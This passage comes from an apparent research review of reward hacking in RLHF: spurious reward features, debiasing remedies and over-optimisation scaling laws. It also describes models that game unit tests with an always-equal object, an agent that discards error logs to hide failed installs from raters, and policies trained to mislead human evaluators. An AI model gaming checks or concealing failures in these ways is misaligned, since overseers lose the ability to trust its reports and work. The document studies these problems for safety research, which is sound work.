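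The evidence that reward models exploit confident tone is weaker than the evidence for the other features. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) lists it among the surface features that reward models exploit but gives no measurement, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test it.

### Splitting the reward into true and spurious parts

The economist Joshua Gans offers a compact way to describe what these features do to a policy. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the reward as

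r(x, y) = α · q(x, y) + (1 − α) · s(x, y)

where q is the probability that the answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward is aligned with acceptability. The optimal policy responds only to the total reward, so s pulls on it in the same way as q does.

Gans gives an example with three possible answers and α = 0.6:

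| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability q | Spurious score s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Under the starting policy, average acceptability is 0.74. The reward looks informative because A beats B on both reward and acceptability, and C is rare. With mild optimisation (τ = 0.03), the policy mostly gives answer A and average acceptability rises to 0.86. Stronger optimisation (τ = 0.005) shifts the policy towards C, which has the highest reward, and average acceptability falls to 0.55. As τ approaches zero, the policy gives only C and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

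The split describes the damage, but comparisons alone cannot reveal which part is spurious, just as they cannot reveal a mistake that raters make consistently. Most remedies therefore start by naming a feature that might be spurious.

### What the remedies gained

Controlling length directly has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues tried strengthening the KL penalty, penalizing length, rescaling the reward and excluding long outputs from training. Some of these runs failed to raise the reward. In the others, outputs were usually shorter than with ordinary RLHF but still longer than at the start, and the reward was lower.

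They also balanced the comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often. On WebGPT, this changed the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, hardly better than guessing. In the formula from Moya and colleagues, balancing sets μ_s to zero, which makes the weight on length negative if better answers tend to be longer. This may explain the slightly negative correlation. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) similarly points out that cancelling a feature's average advantage does not remove the influence it gains through its correlation with content. Augmenting the data worked better on WebGPT. It roughly halved the correlation, to 0.35, with an accuracy of 62.5 per cent.

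Counterfactual training pairs teach the reward model that a feature does not make an answer win. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept that answer as the loser. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The gains were very uneven:

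- For vagueness, disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points.
- For jargon, it fell by 17.1 points.
- For length, it fell by only 3.4 points.
- For list formatting, it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent.
- For flattery, it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did. In the method's training pairs, the answer with the added feature is always the rejected one, so a reward model can learn to penalise lists even where a list is useful.

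In tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose, developers instead try to make the system indifferent to spurious features. They add pairs of equally good answers that differ in those features and pick the winner at random. In the earlier example, the longer answer won 70 per cent of the time. Adding one tie for each original comparison lowers that share to 60 per cent and cuts the longer answer's advantage in reward from 0.85 to 0.41. With three ties per comparison, the advantage is 0.20. Ties reduce the weight on length without reversing it, but they never remove it entirely.

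Training on a tie changes nothing if the policy already treats both answers as equal, so in *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the ties where the policy's implied rewards for the two answers differed most. In one test, a small Llama model recommended hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine a hotel's value, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with value in training but negatively in the test. The model chose correctly 92.1 per cent of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6 per cent with 500 random ones. In a second test, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Selection raised accuracy from 59.3 to 68.4 per cent. The researchers built the misleading features into both tasks, so they knew which ones to vary. With natural preference data, somebody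 first has to establish that two answers are equally good.

Another approach changes the form of the reward. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single score lets training concentrate on whichever quality most affects the score. Their method compares answers along three learned dimensions and rescales each so that none can dominate just by growing larger. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge and a correction for length, the trained model won 56.5 per cent of comparisons with a reference model, against 41.9 per cent for a model trained on a single-score reward model of the same size. Its answers were also about 15 per cent shorter. The length correction does not address any other biases the judge may have, and the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vagueness and flattery.

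### What remains after the named features

Removing the reward for one feature can strengthen another, depending on what developers hold fixed. Suppose the reward adds 0.85 for a longer answer and 0.4 for a list, and the reference policy produces each independently half the time. With τ = 0.5, the optimal policy uses lists 69 per cent of the time. If developers remove the reward for length and leave τ alone, that figure doesn't change. But if they then train until the policy is as far from the reference as before, measured by KL distance, it rises to about 89 per cent, because the optimisation that used to go into length now goes into lists.

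None of these experiments measured whether unnamed features grew in this way. Tien and colleagues' reaching task suggests that partial removal can help, since performance improved as they removed more of the irrelevant inputs. But they could delete a joint angle from the input, whereas a language model's grader has to see the whole answer, including its length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* aims to treat verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy as a single problem, which at least reduces the need for a separate fix for each.

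The hardest feature to remove is the appearance of success. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the work on ties, points out that in training the best way to appear successful is usually to be helpful, honest and harmless. That could change once a system has enough freedom and ability to subvert the people overseeing it. To remove this feature with ties, developers would need pairs of actions that are equally good but don't look equally successful, and someone would have to know they are equally good.

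In the discussion of the post, a reader suggested that developers can only ever judge whether something looks good on careful inspection. The respondent agreed that ties cannot take a system beyond that standard, but said they can reduce the weight it gives to whatever impresses raters at a glance. Debiasing therefore works best against preferences for long answers (Singhal) and jargon (Bharadwaj), which a careful reader can recognise. It protects much less against the mistakes Wentworth worries about, which raters would repeat even after a careful look.

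### The order of learning

In Moya and colleagues' model, causal and spurious features both gain weight from the first training step, at speeds proportional to μ_c and μ_s. Length gains weight faster than quality only if chosen answers differ from rejected ones more in length than in quality. But the model is given its features, whereas a neural network may have to learn them, and length is probably easier to learn to measure than whether an argument is sound.

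*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies the problem in a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, which is the standard way to adjust a network in small steps. The correct rule is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on, so neither input is useful alone. The data also contain a simpler feature that correlates with the right answer. According to the proof, the simpler feature competes with the correct rule during training and eventually suppresses it.

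This is the closest theoretical support for the first stage, and it suggests that learning a shortcut early can keep a network from properly learning the right rule. But if pretrained language models already have the concepts practitioners think they have, a reward model built on one might learn accuracy as easily as length.

Among studies of real reward models, the one by Singhal and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. They examined training dynamics and concluded that length biases in the data easily influence reward models, but this does not establish that the models learn length before quality. No published study appears to have followed a reward model's checkpoints, the copies saved during training, to compare when it learns each. The hypothesis that systems learn surface features first is therefore untested for those trained on human preferences.

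Researchers could test this directly by saving checkpoints of the reward model every few hundred steps and using each one to score two sets of answer pairs. In one set, the paired answers would be equally accurate but differ in length, and in the other they would be the same length but one would contain a planted error. In the training data, length and accuracy would have to predict the preferred answer equally often, say 70 per cent of the time, because otherwise the model might learn length first only because it was the better predictor. Researchers could repeat the test with reward models of different sizes to see whether better pretraining removes any tendency to learn length first.

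Researchers would also have to test the policy, because the hypothesis is about the motives of the system being trained. A policy trained against a fixed reward model might lengthen its answers within a few hundred steps and become more accurate only later, or both changes might happen at the same time. If answers grew longer first and then shortened as accuracy improved, practitioners could treat the extra length as temporary. If the extra length persisted after the policy had become accurate, that would support Turner and Tyre's expectation that early habits last. Researchers could also test the remedies blind. One team would plant an unusual feature in the preference data, and a second team would try to debias the reward model without knowing what the feature was.

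## How do optimisation pressure and capability change the gap?

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer to factual questions. Short answers make up 60 per cent of the total, and half of them are accurate. Medium-length answers make up 39.9 per cent, and 70 per cent of them are accurate. The remaining 0.1 per cent are long, padded answers that look thorough, but only 10 per cent of them are accurate. A reward model that has learned to reward length gives the three kinds 0, 1 and 2 points respectively. Training then follows the exact solution of the usual KL-regularised objective. It multiplies the probability of each kind by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the weight on the KL penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

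| Penalty τ | KL distance | Padded answers | Mean reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0 | 0.1% | 0.40 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.4% | 0.65 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.5% | 0.85 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 12% | 1.09 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 6.71 | 98% | 1.98 | 11% |

The reward model is useful at first, because mild training mostly replaces short answers with medium ones, which are better. Accuracy peaks at about 66 per cent. After that, padded answers become the most common, and accuracy falls far below its starting level while the mean reward keeps rising. A developer who watched only the reward would think the last run was the best.

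In this example τ sets the *optimisation pressure*, meaning how far training pushes the policy towards high scores. Training longer or choosing from more samples also raises the pressure. *Capability* is what the policy can do, including which outputs it can produce and how good they are. The two are easy to confuse because developers tend to train their strongest models hardest.

A more capable model can be more or less accurate under the same optimisation pressure. Suppose a stronger model gets 90 per cent of its medium answers right. With τ = 0.25, overall accuracy rises from 62 to 80 per cent. With τ = 0.1, the improvement makes almost no difference, because the policy hardly ever gives medium answers. If the stronger model is instead better at padding, and starts out giving padded answers 1 per cent of the time at the expense of medium ones, accuracy at τ = 0.25 is only 35 per cent.

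### Pressure against a fixed reward model

Drawing this curve for a real system would require people to rate outputs at many stages of training, which is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which scored pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring one as preferred. The study trained smaller proxy reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. It then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

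They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so the policy itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores update the policy. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score R followed these two formulas:

best-of-n:  R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d(α − β log d)

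The researchers set R to zero for the starting policy and measured it in standard deviations of the gold score. α roughly measures how much the first steps away from the starting policy help, and β how quickly the proxy then goes wrong. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is a KL distance of 6.25, and the gain falls back to zero at a KL distance of 25. Best-of-n sampling has a KL distance of log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per question. Halving β doubles the peak and moves it to a KL distance of 25, which would take about 200 billion samples. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore make this kind of over-optimisation irrelevant in practice,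 at least as measured by the gold model.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with 60,000 samples, and its prediction held. This is much better evidence for the formula than a close fit to results they had already seen.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak for a given size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

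Regressional Goodhart would not explain the fall, because ordinary noise in the proxy shrinks the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, since training took the policy beyond the kinds of answers the proxy had learned from.

A policy with six billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. They also reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL distance. This is some evidence that a bigger policy doesn't automatically exploit its reward model more, although it comes from only two policy sizes.

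A KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL distance from its starting point, but not the gold score. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, which only limits how far the policy moves. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. They also caution against using KL distance to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for a similar effect.

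Their formula also gives a rough value for the practitioners' habit of collecting fresh ratings. Suppose developers split a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by

βd · log k

Ten rounds would then add 2.3βd more than a single round. On the same assumptions, k rounds would move the peak k times as far out. This can't continue indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to break down when rounds become very short. New rounds would not recover the loss from noise, which is part of α.

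None of these measurements include the raters' own errors, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the study's main limitation.

### More data and other graders

A more recent study measured how much pressure a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start with a simple model in which the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average improvement over the starting policy is at most

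σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The data don't distinguish the other answers from one another, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2M.

The limit grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 38 per cent. The two limits also suggest allowing about 2.3 more units of KL distance for every tenfold increase in data. A policy that moves beyond the allowed distance risks over-optimising.

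To test this, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach. They applied pressure by best-of-n sampling and by the e^(r/τ) reweighting from the worked example. A curve based on √(log M) explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

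This suggests that collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not be enough to close the gap. But Aouad and colleagues fixed the dataset in advance and left adaptive collection, in which new comparisons follow the changing policy, for later work. They also didn't train a policy or use human labels.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same rise and fall from over-optimisation also appears in methods that train directly on preferences and in methods that only select among finished outputs, and it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when large models began to fit a weak supervisor's mistakes.

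It also happens when the grader is a program. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests its program passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. One let the program return an object that tested as equal to anything, including the right answer. The true pass rate, measured on a complete set of tests kept out of training, rose to 49 per cent at around step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while the pass rate on the faulty tests climbed to 86 per cent. The model and the tests stayed the same, so in this run only the pressure increased.

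### Why the curve turns

The fitted formulas describe the fall but don't explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation for tasks with a limited number of situations and actions. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. This list of frequencies is a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in that space, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

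Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. While the policy is inside the shape, this also raises the true reward, provided the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't go straight on. It then moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

For example, suppose an assistant has nine units of effort to divide between checking facts, x, and polishing its prose, y. The true value of its work is 2x + y, but raters reward a proxy, x + 2y. The directions in which these two quantities rise fastest are about 37 degrees apart. Starting from no effort, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of polish for each unit of checking. When all nine units are in use, x = 3 and y = 6, so the proxy is 15 and the true value is 12. Trading checking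 for polish still raises the proxy, so training continues to x = 0 and y = 9, where the proxy is 18 and the true value has dropped to 9.

The true value doesn't always fall. If raters had rewarded 2x + 1.5y, training would have shifted effort from polish to checking once there was no spare effort left, and the true value would have kept rising. With a more accurate proxy, the policy is less likely to move the wrong way along a face. More optimisation pressure makes a wrong turn more likely, because the policy runs into more faces and has to turn more sharply.

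Karwowski and colleagues looked for such falls in small artificial tasks, such as grids, cliffs and branching trees, with many different pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 cases. This shows that the effect is common but not inevitable, though the figure depends on how they generated the proxies and can't be used to estimate how often RLHF goes wrong. The fall was milder in agents trained to give less weight to later rewards, which fits the reasoning behind MONA.

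The geometry also gives a rule for stopping training in time. If developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, they should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its gain when the policy can move freely. In the example, θ is 37°, so the threshold is about 60 per cent of the free rate. The gain per unit along the face is only 32 per cent of that rate, so training would stop at the face, with a true value of 12.

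In the experiments this rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward might start to drop. The rule fails if the real angle is larger than θ. Developers could estimate the angle by having experts judge some of the policy's behaviour, but if the experts share the raters' mistakes, their estimate of θ will be too small.

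### Rare errors of enormous size

KL distance is an average over a policy's outputs, so a policy can stay close to its starting point overall and still do something very different once in a while. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when such rare outputs can defeat the KL penalty. They write the proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is the true value and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly very large scores become rare. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, their probability falls at least as fast as some exponential. In a *heavy-tailed* one, such as the distribution of stock market returns, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

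Suppose the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t² chance that an answer scores above t. A new policy behaves the same way 999 times in 1,000, and the other time it gives an answer that scores above 10,000. Its average score is at least 10 points higher, but its KL distance from the starting policy is only about 0.01. If it instead gives an answer that scores above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by at least 10 points, and the KL distance is less than 0.0002. If the scores were light-tailed, with an e^−t chance that an answer scores above t, the first new policy would have a KL distance of about 10.

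Kwa and colleagues prove in general that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL distance from it. If the true value is light-tailed, these policies are hardly more useful than the starting policy. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on how it is done.

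Their second result is more encouraging. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit, although the proxy overstates the gain.

The researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for strings with extreme scores. A language model that produced the highest-scoring string 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL distance of about 13. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so the scores might still have heavy tails.

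These findings seem to conflict with the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed, independent errors should not produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true value, which is also the main objection to applying their second theorem to RLHF. In the worked example, the reward model's error was largest on the least accurate answers. The rewards never exceeded 2, so they had no heavy tail, yet accuracy still fell to 11 per cent. Capping the reward rules out the exploits in the first theorem but does not prevent this sort of decline.

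Selecting answers with high scores can fail to select good ones even when the scoring errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores are exactly right for answers whose value is above 1 or below −1, but for answers in between they contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2. This could describe raters who recognise excellent and terrible work but disagree widely about the rest. An answer that scores above 5 is then over 10,000 times more likely to be a middling answer whose score was raised by error than an excellent one. The average true value of the selected answers stays below 1 however high a score the developers require.

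### When the policy becomes more capable

Greater pressure against a fixed grader therefore tends to widen the gap eventually, as Wentworth expects, though the peak can come only after a lot of optimisation. The best-known evidence that greater capability also widens the gap comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and compared each with the intended reward.

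In one traffic task, an agent controls a car that has to join a motorway. The agent is meant to keep the average journey time short, but its reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merge, which slows the other drivers slightly. Agents with larger networks stop the car on the slip road, and it never completes its journey. The average speed still rises, because the cars on the motorway far outnumber the stopped car and no longer have to slow down.

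For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse by the intended standard. In four of those five, the proxy rose and the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt changes *phase transitions*. Someone who tested only the smaller agents would have seen no sign of the parked car.

The other four rewards show that greater capability can be harmless. One reward, in Riverraid, was for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the researchers judged the agents by the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points, so both measures improved. However, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving at the start of the level.

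Pan and colleagues use the term "optimization power" for both pressure and capability, but their experiments let readers separate the two. In another Riverraid task they varied only the number of training steps, and the true reward rose and then fell, much as it did for language models. In the other tests they changed what the agent could do or know. When a traffic agent could adjust its car's acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. When an epidemic agent received better data on infections, its true reward fell slightly, with no clear change in the proxy.

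That seems to contradict the finding that a language model's size made little difference. One likely reason is that some mistakes in the reward take more skill to exploit than others. An agent must be capable enough to find and carry out the parked-car strategy, whereas even a small policy can exploit a reward model that overrates long answers. The agents in the simulations also learned everything from reward, while a pretrained language model has already learned roughly what a good answer looks like. The evidence from the simulations is therefore strongest for tasks in which exploiting the grader takes skill, as it often does in programming.

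### Tests of stronger language models

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure *reward hacking* in current language models, mostly on programming tasks. They do not show a simple increase with capability:

- *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate fell as capability rose. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often than other models on ambiguous problems, but the benchmark had only nine of those.
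- *SpecBench* (2026) compared how well coding agents did on tests they could see and on tests held back from them. Nearly all models did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their gap was smaller, but even the strongest still had one.
- *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models of different sizes with different reward designs. Larger models hacked less, and a better reward reduced hacking further. With 32 billion parameters, the better reward and clean data, the rate was still 11.9 per cent.

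The first two benchmarks compare finished products, which differ in much more than capability. If the newest models hack less, this may be because their developers penalised hacking during training. The third study is closer to a controlled test, and its result is evidence against the idea that a larger model must exploit a flawed reward more than a smaller one.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a fourth benchmark, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with built-in opportunities to cheat. For most models and games, cheating was more frequent on harder tasks. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

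A benchmark with fixed tasks becomes easier as models improve. Suppose a weak model can solve a task honestly half the time and could pull off a cheat one time in ten. A strong model can solve it 90 per cent of the time and could pull off the cheat 60 per cent of the time. Honest work earns both models more reward than cheating. On a task so hard that the strong model solves it honestly only 30 per cent of the time, cheating earns more reward, and training would reinforce it. The rate of hacking can therefore fall on old tasks while staying steady or rising on the tasks developers actually give their best models. To remove this effect when comparing models, researchers would have to adjust the difficulty so that every model had the same chance of honest success.

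The grader's capability also matters, but again size does not reliably predict performance. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs containing a good answer and one designed to exploit the grader. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit. On "hedge stripping" pairs, one model with three billion parameters preferred the good answer only 21 per cent of the time, which is more direct evidence that a reward model can overrate confidence.

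This does not refute the finding that larger proxies are harder to over-optimise, because Gao and colleagues compared models of one family trained on the same data, while the eight open models come from several families with different training. A developer who changes only the size of a reward model can probably expect a bigger one to be more robust, but cannot assume that a big model from elsewhere is more robust than a small one.

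### What good early results can show

Arbital's context-disaster argument is a general warning that a system may behave well only until it has better options. The measurements let us say more precisely which good results are informative.

A clean sample of outputs before training is weak evidence about a fault that training will make common, so practitioners keep checking as training proceeds. In the worked example, checking at τ = 0.5, they would find about 15 padded answers in 1,000 while accuracy was still near its peak. By τ = 0.1, nearly every answer is padded.

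A strong correlation between proxy and true reward early in training does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation when their agents had completed less than 1 per cent of their training. It was clearly positive in most of the tasks, but in several of those, further training or a larger network still led to reward hacking. The early correlation reflects only the agent's behaviour at that point, which does not yet include the exploit.

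Early measurements predict later ones best when the change is smooth and someone measures the true goal. Gold scores from up to 1,000 samples correctly predicted the results with 60,000. Proxy scores could not have done this, and Gao and colleagues failed to find a satisfactory formula even for the proxy scores. The method would also have failed on the motorway, where performance changed abruptly. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector did poorly on at least one task.

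In the coding experiment, the rate of hacking alone was a poor predictor of later hacking. Beigi and colleagues also gave the model a fixed set of programs that cheated the tests and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Some saved copies of the model cheated less than 5 per cent of the time but answered these questions well. Twenty training steps later, they cheated 37 per cent of the time on average. Copies that already cheated 15 to 30 per cent of the time but answered the questions badly reached only 25 per cent.

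A low cheating rate after a correction can also be misleading, because the model may relearn the exploit quickly. When the cheating rate had reached 40 per cent, Beigi and colleagues replaced the faulty tests with the complete ones. The rate fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent. After 80 steps they brought the faulty tests back, and the model was cheating regularly again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Developers who have repaired a grader could check for this by briefly training a copy of the corrected model against the old grader to see how quickly the exploit returns.

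## Do systems learn to exploit human judgement?

When a reward model overrates padding, a person who reads the padded answer can disagree. The problem is harder when people themselves wrongly approve of an output, as the raters did when a simulated hand seemed to grasp an object. Training on approval can produce such outputs in two ways.

One way systems can learn to exploit human judgement is through selection alone. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 wrong answers, 50 of which happen to contain an invented statistic, and raters approve of those 50 more often than the rest. Training will make invented statistics more common, even if the policy has no representation of the raters.

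A policy could also learn to exploit human judgement by modelling people. It might represent what a reader knows and is likely to check, and invent a statistic only for a reader who can't look it up. Selection can reinforce a trick only after the policy has happened to produce it, but a policy with a model of people could work out what would fool a new rater on a new task before being rewarded for doing so. Wentworth's argument depends on this ability, so it matters whether an experiment has found a policy that models people or one that repeats reinforced tricks.

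### What raters cannot see

Raters usually judge a record of what a system did, and the record may leave things out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in that situation. Let s be everything that happened during a task and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only part of s, forms a belief about what else might have happened, and judges the task by its average value under that belief. Call this apparent value G_obs(s). The rater can then be wrong in two directions:

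E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The *overestimation error*, E⁺, is the amount by which the work looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error*, E⁻, is the amount by which it looks worse. Both are the rater's errors, not the reward model's.

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and average apparent value are both higher. The definition doesn't require intent, and a policy can meet it without representing the rater at all.

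In one of the team's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA. The driver always installs, but CUDA may fail. The agent can use an ordinary command, which records any error in a log, or a command that discards error messages. The rater sees only the log. If both installations succeed, the agent earns 11 points. A logged CUDA failure is worth −4, and a hidden one is worth −5 because the rater dislikes concealment. Stopping after the driver is worth 1.

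If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely. The silent log then looks worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure the agent recorded. If the installation works half the time, the two commands compare as follows:

| Command | True average value | Apparent average value |
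|---|---|---|
| Records errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF optimises the right-hand column, so it selects the command that discards errors. The average overestimation error is 1.5 points, and the rater is worse off by half a point. Honest logging would look better only if the rater were more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. In general the threshold is 5/(5 + c), where c is the extra penalty the rater assigns to concealment. If c rises from 1 to 5, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

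More suspicion does not always help. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the best course is to install the driver and stop. A rater who is 90 per cent sure that silence means concealment values the resulting log at −4.4. An agent that openly tries the installation, and usually fails, averages −2.5. RLHF therefore selects the pointless attempt, because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the policy reduces the rater's underestimation error but also lowers the true value of the work. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, leaving no time to plan the next week.

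The paper's main theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations. In these cases, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best.

The team also simulated the example. They fitted rewards to an artificial rater's choices and calculated the best policy for those rewards. The best policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the level of suspicion the formula predicts. Each policy was just a list of one action for each of the environment's seven states, so it could not contain a model of the rater, and selection alone was enough to produce concealment.

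Two approaches could solve this problem in theory. First, if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would agree on average. For example, a rater who knew that the agent always hid its failures would interpret a silent log correctly. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and it would be especially hard during training, when the policy keeps changing. Second, developers could tell the learning algorithm what the rater believes after seeing each log. In four small tests, this produced the truly best policy three times. In the fourth, the example with even odds, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation there leaves the same log whichever command the agent used, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater values each kind of success separately.

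The theorem establishes an incentive to exploit human judgement. Experiments are needed to determine whether a language model finds ways to do so under ordinary training, and whether they work on real people.

### Evaluators with three minutes or ten

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment with about 150 hours of human judgements. They chose two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. In the first, a seven-billion-parameter language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

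For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to judgements on that task, and another against a general reward model fitted to people's choices between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how they saw people evaluate code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness had a lower correlation with human verdicts, at 0.49.

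People judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
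|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
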